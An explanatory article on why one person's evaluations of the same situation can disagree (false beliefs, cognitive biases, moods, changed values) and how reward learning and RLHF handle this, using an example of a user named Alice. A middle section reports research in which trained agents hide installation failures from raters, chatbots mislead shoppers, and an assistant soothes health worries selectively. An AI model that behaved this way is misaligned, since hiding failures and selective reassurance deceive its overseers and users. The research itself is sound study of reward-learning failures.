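# When a Person's Evaluations of the Same Situation Disagree: False Beliefs, Cognitive Biases, Emotional States and Changed Values

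## What does it mean for one person's evaluations to disagree?

An evaluation is the judgment a person gives of a situation at one time, as a rating, a choice or an instruction. Two evaluations disagree when the same person judges the same situation differently at different times. AI systems learn from people's evaluations during training and act on them in use, so when two disagree, the system has to treat one as authoritative. Which one it should be depends largely on why the person's judgment changed. The cause may be a false belief, a cognitive bias, a passing emotional state or a real change of values.

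*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both messages. The paper does not specify why Alice changed her mind, and at least four explanations fit.

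Alice may have read an article that wrongly said her doctors had overstated her risk. She still wants what she wanted before, but she now has a false belief about how the meal will affect her health.

Or she may know the risk as well as ever, but give the meal more weight than she would if she compared the two well in advance, because the food is twenty minutes away and the harm is twenty years away. This is a cognitive bias, a systematic error of reasoning. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, list this overweighting of immediate rewards among the biases that distort the human feedback used to train AI.

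In a third version, Alice is upset after a bad day. Psychologists call a drive or feeling like this a visceral factor. Like hunger or anger, it changes what a person wants while it lasts. By morning she will probably be glad if the order never went through.

In the fourth, Alice's values have changed. She has gradually come to care more about meals with her friends than about a longer life. She has her facts right, has thought about it calmly, and would say the same thing tomorrow.

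She could type the same words to the assistant in all four versions, but the helpful reply would range from correcting an error to placing the order. The first three versions correspond roughly to the factual errors, careless reasoning and strong emotions that the economist John Harsanyi thought could distort a preference, but the fourth is not on his list.

### How an AI learns what a person values

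A reward function is a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how good someone considers it. Alice's might assign 2 to a dinner of grilled fish and 1 to a burger. Engineers want such a rule so that a computer can search for the behaviour with the highest total. Writing the rule by hand is hard because few people can state in advance everything they care about and how much. Researchers therefore often infer a reward function from what people choose, rate, say or do, a method called reward learning.

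The evidence can take many forms, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that most of them can be treated as choices from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. A person comparing two robot routes picks one of them. A person who switches a robot off chooses that over letting it continue, so the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. An instruction is a choice among the things the person might have said. Alice likewise first chooses "refuse me" over saying nothing, and later chooses "order it" over letting the refusal stand. A system that assumes a single reward function behind both messages now has conflicting evidence about it.

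The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Other stages reward a model for answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems, while RLHF deals with qualities that people have to judge.

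### The standard choice model

To get from choices to numbers, a reward learner needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one, for a choice between options A and B, is

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward function, and β, the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. If the fish has a reward of 2 and the burger has a reward of 1, then with β = 1 Alice picks the fish with probability logistic(1), or about 73 per cent. That probability is 50 per cent with β = 0 and about 95 per cent with β = 3, and it approaches 100 per cent as β grows without limit. Lambert points out that only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities.

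The learner applies the formula in reverse, working from choices back to rewards. If Alice picks the fish on 73 evenings out of 100, the learner finds that β times the difference in reward is about 1. The choices alone do not determine β and the difference separately, because a β of 2 and a difference of one half fit as well as a β of 1 and a difference of 1. Horter and colleagues note that in practice developers usually treat β as a fixed constant.

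The model is a useful approximation, but it assumes that a single reward function lies behind all of a person's choices and does not change while the data are collected. It also treats every departure from that function as the same kind of random noise. Under this assumption, the person is always more likely to choose the better option than the worse one, and mistakes become rarer as the difference in value grows.

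A bias, by contrast, pushes the same way each time. Suppose Alice truly values the fish more, yet orders the burger on 60 evenings out of 100 because it is close at hand. The fitted model scores the burger higher, by about 0.4, and more evenings like these only make the wrong answer look more certain. Carroll and colleagues add that reward learners are generally built on the assumption that people have full information when they give feedback. They give the example of a weak chess player, from whose blunders a reward learner would infer that the player wanted to lose.

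### A reward function for each cognitive state

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given time as what the best available reward-learning method would output if run on the person then to learn how they would currently evaluate any step the AI might take. The reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which they write as θ (theta) and which covers everything inside the person that affects an evaluation, including beliefs, emotions and values.

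In their notation R_θ(s, a, s′) is the number that a person in state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. For two states θ and θ′ it is possible that

R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′).

Suppose the step is "Alice asks for fast food, the assistant orders it, the food arrives". Alice in January might give this step −10, and Alice in March might give it +5. Both are evaluations of the same event. Alice's January instruction was about exactly such requests, so she had judged the event before it happened. A reward function in this sense covers situations the person is not in, including ones in which they would feel differently, so a person can object today to something they expect to welcome later.

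The definition isn't meant to identify what Alice "really" wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could get access to a true reward function, even if people have one. They claim only that running any such method on the same person at two times far enough apart (they suggest eighty years) will almost surely produce different outputs.

One person's evaluations of the same situation may come to disagree within two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinking habits before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs came back twice in each session, with the features reordered and the patients' positions on the screen shuffled so that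 participants would not remember them. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer around 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They differed more often when the pair involved harder trade-offs.

The choice model predicts some wavering of this kind even when a person's reward function stays the same. With β = 1, someone who scores one patient 2.2 points above the other will still pick the lower-scoring patient about one time in ten. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant noise would not produce that pattern, so some people's way of judging had probably shifted. For some participants, the later models used fewer features of the patients. These participants may have worked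 out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting bored, and their choices alone do not show which.

### How four sources become one number

The same gap in the record affects Alice. A reward model trains on the options and her choice between them. For each comparison, training lowers a penalty, −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen option's score rises above the other's. That expression includes neither the article she read nor her bad day. If Alice makes the same choices in all four versions, training produces the same scores, and "+5 for fast food" may reflect a mistake, an impulse, a mood or a conviction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such methods learn something that corresponds to a person's cognitive state, and that calling it the person's preferences overstates what they learn.

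When the data come from many occasions, the method also mixes the states together. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the training data. It proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each rival it beats on each ballot. Much of the paper is about differences between users, but a single person who answers in different moods also introduces hidden context.

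The Borda count uses rankings and ignores how strongly anyone holds them. Suppose that on 40 evenings out of 100 Alice is calm and values the fish 10 points above the burger, while on the other 60 she is upset and values the burger 2 points above the fish. With β = 1, she picks the fish on almost every calm evening and on about 12 per cent of the upset ones, or roughly 47 evenings in all. A reward model fitted to all her choices puts the burger slightly ahead because she picked it more often. Averaging the strengths of her evaluations would instead put the fish ahead by 2.8 points (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2), but that average makes sense only if the numbers from her two states share a scale, which is disputed.

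Collecting all the feedback at one moment would avoid mixing the person's different states, but it would capture only one of them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings users give straight after an exchange with a chatbot may overweight surface qualities and underweight outcomes that only emerge later. Lambert notes that raters' preferences can shift even within one sitting, as they label many examples in a row, while the training treats the labels as independent.

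### A change of circumstances

A person's answer can change without their evaluations disagreeing. For example, someone may want breakfast at seven but not at eight, because they have just eaten. Carroll and colleagues use this example of satiation and say it is debatable whether the person's reward function has changed.

One way to tell whether a person's evaluations disagree is to describe both situations fully and ask the person to judge each one at both times. Someone who wants breakfast at seven but not a second breakfast at eight would say at both times that the first is a good idea and the second is a bad one. Their judgment of each breakfast stays the same, and the two judgments differ because the situations differ. A single reward function can represent both evaluations if the description of the situation includes whether the person has eaten.

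The same test applies to a fifth version of Alice's story, in which new medical results show that her condition has cleared up. If January Alice would have said "in that case, order what you like", her instruction was about a danger that no longer exists, and her two messages do not conflict. In the version with the false article, however, the danger is as great as before and only her belief about it has changed, so January Alice, told the facts, would still want the refusal.

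Moods are harder to classify. One could treat being upset as a circumstance, like being full, and say that fast food is worth more to Alice on bad days. Whether that is right depends on what she thinks about bad days when she is calm. If she thinks "when I'm miserable, let me have the burger", then her calm and upset evaluations agree. But Alice asked the assistant to refuse *any* later request, including those made on bad days, and on the bad day she rejects that policy, so her two evaluations disagree.

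Carroll and colleagues consider generalising the breakfast solution by putting the whole cognitive state θ into the description of the situation, leaving one reward function that never changes. They find that this does not settle which evaluation should count. The enlarged description records Alice's state when the food arrives, but not whether to use her evaluation at the time or her evaluation in January. The most natural reading is to score each moment by the person's state at that moment, but that is only one of several objectives an AI might optimise. Adding "has just eaten" to the description did not raise this problem because the person's earlier and later selves agreed on how having eaten should affect the evaluation.

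### What counts as a "reward change"

Researchers disagree about how many of Alice's four versions involve a change in her reward function. On a narrow view, only the last one does. On this view, biases and passing feelings distort her evaluations without changing her reward function, and a new belief changes only what economists call derived preferences. For example, Alice wants salad because she has a more fundamental desire to stay healthy and believes salad helps. If she stopped believing that, she would no longer want salad but would still want to be healthy. Economists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether transient factors count as changes in taste.

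On a broad view, any change in what the learning method outputs counts as a reward change. Carroll and colleagues build their formal framework on this view, although they say it seems strange to call a mere change of belief a change in the reward function. They do so because excluding a factor requires first separating it from the reward function, which current methods mostly cannot do. For now, then, a factor counts as part of the reward function unless the best available method can separate it.

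Separating a factor also takes more than better measurement. Even if engineers could model Alice's beliefs separately from the other factors, they would still have to stop the assistant from raising its score by deceiving her. One way is to score every outcome as she would if her beliefs were correct, but that rule already favours one of her evaluations over another. It may well be the right rule, but choosing it requires a judgment about what Alice is owed, which engineers could not derive from data about her choices alone.

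The narrow view is a better guide to what matters for Alice, but the broad view more accurately describes what present methods learn. To keep the two separate, we can use "reward change" for any difference between R_θ and R_θ′, and "value change" for a change in what a person cares about for its own sake that is not explained by new information, error or mood.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It lists several ways preferences change, including learning, reflection, drift, deliberate choice and adaptation to what is available. Learning and reflection can leave a person with better-informed preferences, which gives an assistant a reason to favor the later preferences over the earlier ones. After what the paper calls genuine value change, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so the assistant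 no longer has that reason. Adaptation is hard to classify in any such scheme. If Alice stopped hoping for a long life because she could not afford treatment, she might sincerely care about it less, but few people would want an assistant to take her new priorities at face value.

A single case can also have several sources. Alice may be upset, find the false article more convincing as a result, and already have the restaurant's menu open. Suppose she rated the fast-food order at −3 in January, and by March the article has added 2 points and her mood another 2, bringing the rating to +1. Correcting the belief would lower the rating to −1, and so would waiting for the mood to pass. Either would reverse her request, so it would be wrong to call either the belief or the mood *the* cause.

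If she has also come to value evenings with her friends, that adds 2 more points and brings the rating to +3. Correcting the belief alone lowers it only to +1, so she still wants the food. If her mood also lifts, the rating drops to −1 and she no longer wants it, even though her values really have changed. Real influences may not add up this neatly, but an assistant that finds one error behind a request has not shown that the person would drop the request if that error were corrected.

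## What if one of the evaluations rests on a false belief?

In the first version of Alice's story, a false article reversed her evaluation of the fast food without changing what she cared about. Decision theory describes such a reversal by splitting an evaluation into what a person believes and what they value:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(a, s).

EU(a) is the expected utility of an action a. The sum is over the possible states of the world, s. P(s) represents the person's beliefs and is the probability they give to each state. The utility u(a, s) represents their values and is how good the action would be for them in that state.

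Suppose Alice thinks the meal will either set back her health, which she rates at −40, or do no harm and give her enjoyment, which she rates at +10. Going without is worth 0. In January she trusts her doctors and puts the chance of harm at 40 per cent, so ordering is worth 0.4 × (−40) + 0.6 × 10 = −10. By March the article has persuaded her that the chance is only 10 per cent, so ordering is worth 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 10 = +5. Her evaluation has gone from negative to positive, although both utilities have stayed the same. With these utilities, she wants the meal only if she puts the chance of harm below 20 per cent.

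Alice would also arrive at +5 if she still put the chance at 40 per cent but now minded the harm much less, rating it at −2.5. Whether her estimate of the chance or her values changed matters when the assistant makes other decisions, such as whether to remind her to refill a prescription that prevents the same harm. If it attributes her request to her values, it will conclude that she hardly minds the harm and let the prescription lapse.

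### Raters who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, the false belief is often about what the AI itself has done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem at a time when ChatGPT had begun to use web pages that its users never saw but still collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In their model, the rater sees an observation o, forms a belief about the events behind it, and scores those believed events. The usual choice formula then becomes

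P(o over o′) = logistic(β(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])),

where G is the true total reward of a sequence of events and E[G | o] is the total the rater expects after seeing o. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. It therefore learns how good each sequence looks and trains the AI to look good.

Their main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer while the rater reads the log. The agent can skip a difficult second package, or try to install it with error messages either shown or suppressed. If the log contains nothing about the package, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

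Some invented numbers show how the rater's guess affects training. Let a success be worth 5, skipping 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −7, because hidden failures are harder to repair. Attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time. Trying openly is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and trying with errors hidden is worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 7 = 0.2. But suppose the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure only 10 per cent of the time. They score silence at −0.7, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.72, and training favours it. Training favours trying openly only if the rater thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than about 71 per cent of the time. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on their own version of this example, the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them honestly at exactly the point the theory predicted.

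Deceptive inflation occurs when an AI leads a rater to overestimate its behaviour more than the rater would overestimate the truly best behaviour, and the AI gets a higher apparent score as a result. The definition does not require the AI to intend anything.

Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message, so the rater suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the AI makes the rater underestimate it less but does worse overall. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan next steps.

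Their central theorem covers cases in which the same events always produce the same observation. If the behaviour that scores best under RLHF is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour does not score best under RLHF, then the RLHF behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the same gap and defines an AI's evaluation error as the score it appears to earn minus the score it truly earns.

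A rater who later finds the hidden error will judge the installation differently, even though they still want the same things. Alice's evaluation changed in the same way, but here the AI's behaviour causes the false belief, and training rewards that behaviour.

### Reading feedback through the rater's beliefs

One remedy is to treat the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball. If the learning system takes into account that they believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can use the mistaken praise as evidence that they value grasping.

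Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features. For each feature, they multiply how strongly the person believes it is present by how much the person likes it, and the rating is the sum of these products. In their example, a child rates four stories. A story with rule-breaking and a moral gets −3, one with non-linear storytelling and a moral gets 1, and a scary one with a moral gets 0. The fourth story has three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral, and gets 4. The second and fourth ratings together imply that the child values non-linear storytelling at 2 and morals at −1. The first and third ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to find all four values, provided the learner knows what the child noticed in each story.

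The method fails when something the person cares about never shows up in their beliefs. Suppose a reviewer rates several pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Their ratings would be the same whether they hated security holes or loved them, so a reward function that favours holes fits the data perfectly. If the reviewer also rates a piece of code in which they do spot a hole, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still miss the other one. The person's beliefs can sometimes be wrong, but they have to vary enough across examples to separate the things the person cares about.

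Sometimes no amount of feedback is enough to work out what the rater values. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's feedback therefore can't show how they would value each kind of success separately, even if the learner has a perfect model of their beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested four simulated settings in which standard RLHF failed. A learner that took account of the rater's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

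All this assumes that someone can model the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace an exact one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one can, and if the feedback then leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. In their theoretical paper, they propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they do not test the proposal.

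### One goal, two sets of beliefs

People also have beliefs about what will happen next. A chess player who prefers positions in which they have captured the queen usually wants to win and thinks the capture will help. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model this by scoring a short clip of behaviour as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

The r terms are the rewards for what happens in the clip. V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the clip's final state, and this expectation may be quite wrong. The learner estimates r and V separately, so a mistaken forecast changes its estimate of V but not the goal represented by r.

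They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed that a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, which would put every corner close to the goal. The two made different choices between clips, yet the learner inferred the same reward function from each. A learner that assumes people understand the environment would instead infer from a preference for the wrong corner that the person values that corner.

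In a world of only 25 squares, with clips that never ended on the same square, the learner needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring its typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. The simulated people followed the choice formula exactly and, unlike the reader of the installation log, saw correctly what happened in each clip.

Comparing clips that end in the same state speeds up the learning, because the two forecasts cancel out. An assistant can do something similar in conversation by asking Alice whether she would order if the chance of harm were 40 per cent. It could learn about her values from her answer whatever she now believes the chance to be, as long as she can take the supposition seriously.

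### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A rater can see everything in a clip and still be wrong about what the AI that learns from it will be able to do. For an excellent driver, a short road along a cliff is better than a longer one inland, but a poor driver who learns to prefer the cliff road may go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that raters should judge actions by what the AI will be able to do after training.

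They first simulated raters who held different beliefs about how often an agent would move at random in a grid with deadly squares. An agent that never moved at random scored an average of 7.92 when the raters knew this, and 3.47 when they thought half its moves would be random. When half its moves really were random, it scored −7.36 with raters who knew this. With raters who assumed perfect control, it scored −8.45 because it learned to walk too close to the deadly squares. But when 10 per cent of its moves were random, the agent did better with raters who assumed perfect control than with raters who knew the true rate.

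They then asked people to compare 15 pairs of driving videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both drove legally. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and included only the answers participants were extremely confident about.

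People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. Still, this is a real-world case of a belief shifting people's evaluations of the same clips. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an AI's known limitations and keeping them updated as training proceeds.

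### Ratings before and after the outcome

A more direct remedy is to wait until people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the utility a person expects given what they believe after talking to an AI. Hindsight value is calculated from a prediction of events that does not depend on what the AI told them. An AI can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by helping them choose well.

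They tested the idea on shopping chatbots. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the conversations. In ordinary RLHF, the judge compared conversations without knowing how the purchase turned out. In hindsight simulation, it gave feedback after a model had simulated the purchase and its result.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios, with ten people using each chatbot in each scenario. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, all participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. True utility was 0 for buying nothing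 and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one had on average left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. First ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47). The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 probably understates the buyers' disappointment, because it includes people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new before their second rating.

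The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate either. When Llama-2-7B, the small model being trained, also predicted the outcomes, average utility in one set of simulated tests was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model predicted them and −0.71 without hindsight. Hindsight feedback helps mainly because the chatbot's sales talk cannot alter the prediction.

The study is good evidence that people's evaluations can reverse when a false belief is corrected, but it covers an easy kind of case. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a plain fact, and the experimenters assigned the requirement, so nobody could dispute the facts or discover a new goal. The training feedback also came from a simulated judge. In a separate check, the judge's verdicts matched those of the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, which is reassuring for shopping but is little evidence about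 decisions involving health or relationships.

An evaluation made in hindsight can also rest on incomplete information. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did as well. The customer could still be satisfied with the racks, because the feedback covered only the product they had bought. Similarly, someone whom a chatbot talks out of a good purchase may never learn that it would have been good.

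### Bad luck and bad judgment

Luck can also affect how a person evaluates a choice once she knows the outcome. Suppose the chance that a meal harms Alice is 10 per cent, so that ordering it is worth +5 to her. One time in ten, the meal will harm her, leaving her at −40, and she may well say that she should never have ordered it. Although she now knows what happened, her decision was sound given what anyone could have known when she ordered. An assistant that always deferred to her later evaluation would treat unlucky choices as mistakes and reckless choices that turned out well as good ones.

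Averaging over many outcomes removes the effect of luck if people report how good each outcome was, but it may fail if they only compare pairs, as in most RLHF. Suppose Alice's risky meal is compared with a dinner that is certain to be worth 8. The certain dinner is better on average, by 8 to 5, but the risky meal turns out better nine times out of ten, so a learner that sees only which dinner turned out better will rank the risky meal higher. This problem hardly arose in the shopping study, because the product's features determined whether the purchase was suitable, but it would be central for medical or financial advice.

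Lang and colleagues describe a mathematical example in which RLHF rewards an AI for hiding bad luck and for revealing good luck, even when revealing it has a downside, although the AI controls neither kind of luck.

### Does the better-informed evaluation have authority?

In the first version of the Alice example, the case for her January evaluation is strong because her utilities are the same in both months and her January belief is closer to the truth. At the true risk of 40 per cent, ordering is worth −10 *by her March utilities*. March Alice therefore has a reason to defer to January Alice that does not depend on anyone else's idea of a good life. Philosophers who define a person's good as what they would want with full information extend this reasoning to all of a person's preferences.

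The better-informed evaluation can be the earlier or the later one. People in the shopping study knew more at the second rating, whereas Alice knew more in January. Often neither evaluation is better informed overall. Alice may have had better medical figures in January, but by March she knew what two months of refused requests felt like. Extra information can even make an evaluation worse. If Alice learns that the restaurant has cut the salt in its burgers, but not that it has doubled their size, she gains a true belief but estimates the risk less accurately.

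It also matters who decides which belief is false. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. He never wants to see them, but once exposed, he always wants to. Most people would side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a different story, in which the influence may seem desirable. Suppose Bob starts out believing a falsehood and the AI shows him accurate reporting. The formal model doesn't specify which belief is true, so the AI has to work that out from evidence about the world, and it may get this wrong.

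Disagreement among experts about the facts does not always affect the decision. If estimates of Alice's risk run from 25 to 45 per cent, all are above her 20 per cent cut-off, and the assistant can tell her that the meal is too risky by her own standards without settling the dispute. If they run from 10 to 40 per cent, the decision depends on whose estimate she trusts. An assistant that used its own estimate without telling her about the others would be making a choice that is hers to make.

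Some beliefs are even harder to separate from a person's values. For example, a woman might avoid pork for religious reasons while her assistant considers her religion's claims unlikely. If the assistant combined its own probabilities with her utilities, it might conclude that she should have the pork. It would be assuming that her beliefs can change while everything else about her stays the same. But her faith has probably shaped her friendships, her sense of who she is and what she finds disgusting. Without it she would have partly different values, so what she would order then is weak evidence about what to serve her now. The assistant should take such beliefs as given when it plans her meals, and discuss them if she raises the subject.

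### Informing and overriding

A plainly false belief is not enough reason for the AI to act against the person's request. The AI can inform Alice by giving her the evidence and letting her revise her own estimate and decision. If it instead replaces her estimate with its own, redoes the calculation and acts on the result, it overrides her. It would be using the same facts, but taking the decision away from her.

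John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, he thought, a bystander may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If the danger is only possible, the bystander should warn them and let them decide whether crossing is worth the risk. People do not lose their claim to run their own lives every time they make a mistake. If they did, anyone better informed could always take over, and AIs may soon be better informed than people on many subjects.

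Another practical reason to inform Alice first is that the assistant may be wrong about the risk, her utilities, or why she changed her mind. If the article was the only cause, showing her that it is wrong should make her withdraw the request. If she understands the true risk and still wants the food, something else is causing her request, which the assistant would not find out by overriding her.

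Informing Alice has to mean more than changing her mind. A fair account includes the facts that bear most on her decision, whichever way they point, and how certain they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, which learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. With the numbers used here, lowering her estimate of the risk from 40 to 10 per cent raises her evaluation of the meal by 15 points and does nothing for her health. An assistant could do this by telling her only the true facts that are reassuring. It could also frighten her out of the meal by telling her only the alarming ones. Even for a good cause, that would be much closer to overriding her than to informing her.

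So when Alice asks for the fast food, the assistant should, before ordering it, tell her that the article misreported her risk, show her what her doctors based their figure on, and ask what she would like to do. She will probably drop the request. If she accepts the correction and still asks for the food, her evaluation no longer rests on the false belief, and the article is no longer a reason for the assistant to refuse.

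The case is hardest when she hears the correction and still believes the article. If she had never given the January instruction, the assistant should place the order, since the risk is mainly hers and she has been fairly warned. But in January, when she was better informed, she asked it to refuse this kind of request, and she has learned nothing true since then that counts against that instruction. The assistant may therefore decline to order the meal, as long as it tells her why and doesn't try to stop her from ordering it herself.

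## What if one of them reflects a cognitive bias?

In the second version of Alice's story, she has her facts right in March and cares about the same things as in January, but she weighs them differently. Nobody has the time or attention to work through every consequence of every choice, so people rely on shortcuts that are good enough most of the time. The economist Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality. Horter and colleagues say the shortcuts trade accuracy for speed, and point out that an AI trained on human feedback can pick them up even though it does not have the same time limits. Some of the resulting errors are random noise, and others are biases.

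### Why a bias does not average out

Stuart Armstrong's *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* gives a simple model. Someone values a cordless keyboard at $25, but when asked its value, they give answers that vary randomly around $25 with a standard deviation of $5. The average of 100 answers will usually fall within a dollar of $25, and the average of 10,000 within ten cents.

Now suppose that before each answer they hear an irrelevant number, s, between 0 and 99. In one experiment, researchers asked American students whether they would buy a product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked what they would pay. The digits strongly influenced the offers, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In Armstrong's model, the valuation becomes ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s, plus the same noise. If s averages 50, the answers average $31.25. Ten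 thousand answers are enough to estimate that average to within about 20 cents, but the average itself is still $6.25 too high.

The rationality parameter β covers only random error. If people who have heard high numbers keep buying the keyboard at $35, a learner that models error only with β will eventually conclude that the keyboard is worth at least $35 to them. A learner could instead attribute the purchases to anchoring. But Armstrong shows that this explanation fits the answers no better than one in which people reason perfectly and really do value keyboards more after hearing a high number, so behaviour alone may not show which is right.

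Framing is another common bias. People tend to accept an operation more readily when a surgeon tells them that 90 out of 100 people survive it than when the surgeon says that 10 out of 100 die. Both descriptions contain the same information, so unlike a false belief, this bias can't be corrected by supplying a missing fact.

There isn't always a neutral way to ask the question, either. An experimenter can remove an anchor by not mentioning a number, but cannot describe an operation without choosing a wording. An assistant that always talked about survival would get consistent answers from its user, but its wording would partly determine them. Giving the survival and mortality figures together is fairer, though it may not entirely remove the effect.

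### Present bias in numbers

Alice's bias concerns time. A standard formula, which *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* attributes to the psychologist James Mazur, gives the present value of a delayed reward as

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Suppose someone can have 50 units on a certain date or 100 units five days later, and k is 1 per day. That is much steeper than people usually are about money, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

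| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.55 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 |

Ten days ahead, the person prefers to wait for the 100. Four days ahead they are indifferent, and on the day itself they strongly prefer the 50. Their preference changes even though the rewards, the five-day gap between them and k stay the same, because the five extra days raise the denominator only from 11 to 16 when the choice is ten days away, but from 1 to 6 on the day.

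Exponential discounting, V = Ae^(−kD), does not produce this reversal, because five extra days always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion. If k is below about 0.14 per day, the person prefers the 100 however far off the rewards are, and if k is higher, they always prefer the 50.

In 1983, the psychologist George Ainslie and a colleague reported answers that fit the first formula. Many people said they would take $50 immediately over $100 in six months, but not $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Others would still take the $50 at three months, but not when both dates were a year or more away. The second group's preference reversed even though neither choice offered immediate money, so the excitement of an immediate reward cannot fully explain the reversals.

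But such answers don't prove a bias. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that the same formula can describe a sensible person who fears that a promised reward may never arrive and doesn't know how often such promises fail. Today this person could reasonably prefer 50 now to 100 in five days, and also prefer 100 in fifteen days to 50 in ten. If ten days pass and the offer still stands, they have learned that it is fairly reliable. In Sozou's model, their k would fall from 1 to 1/11, which makes the 100 worth 68.75, so they would keep waiting. To find a real reversal, a researcher has to follow the same person over time instead of asking about several dates in one sitting.

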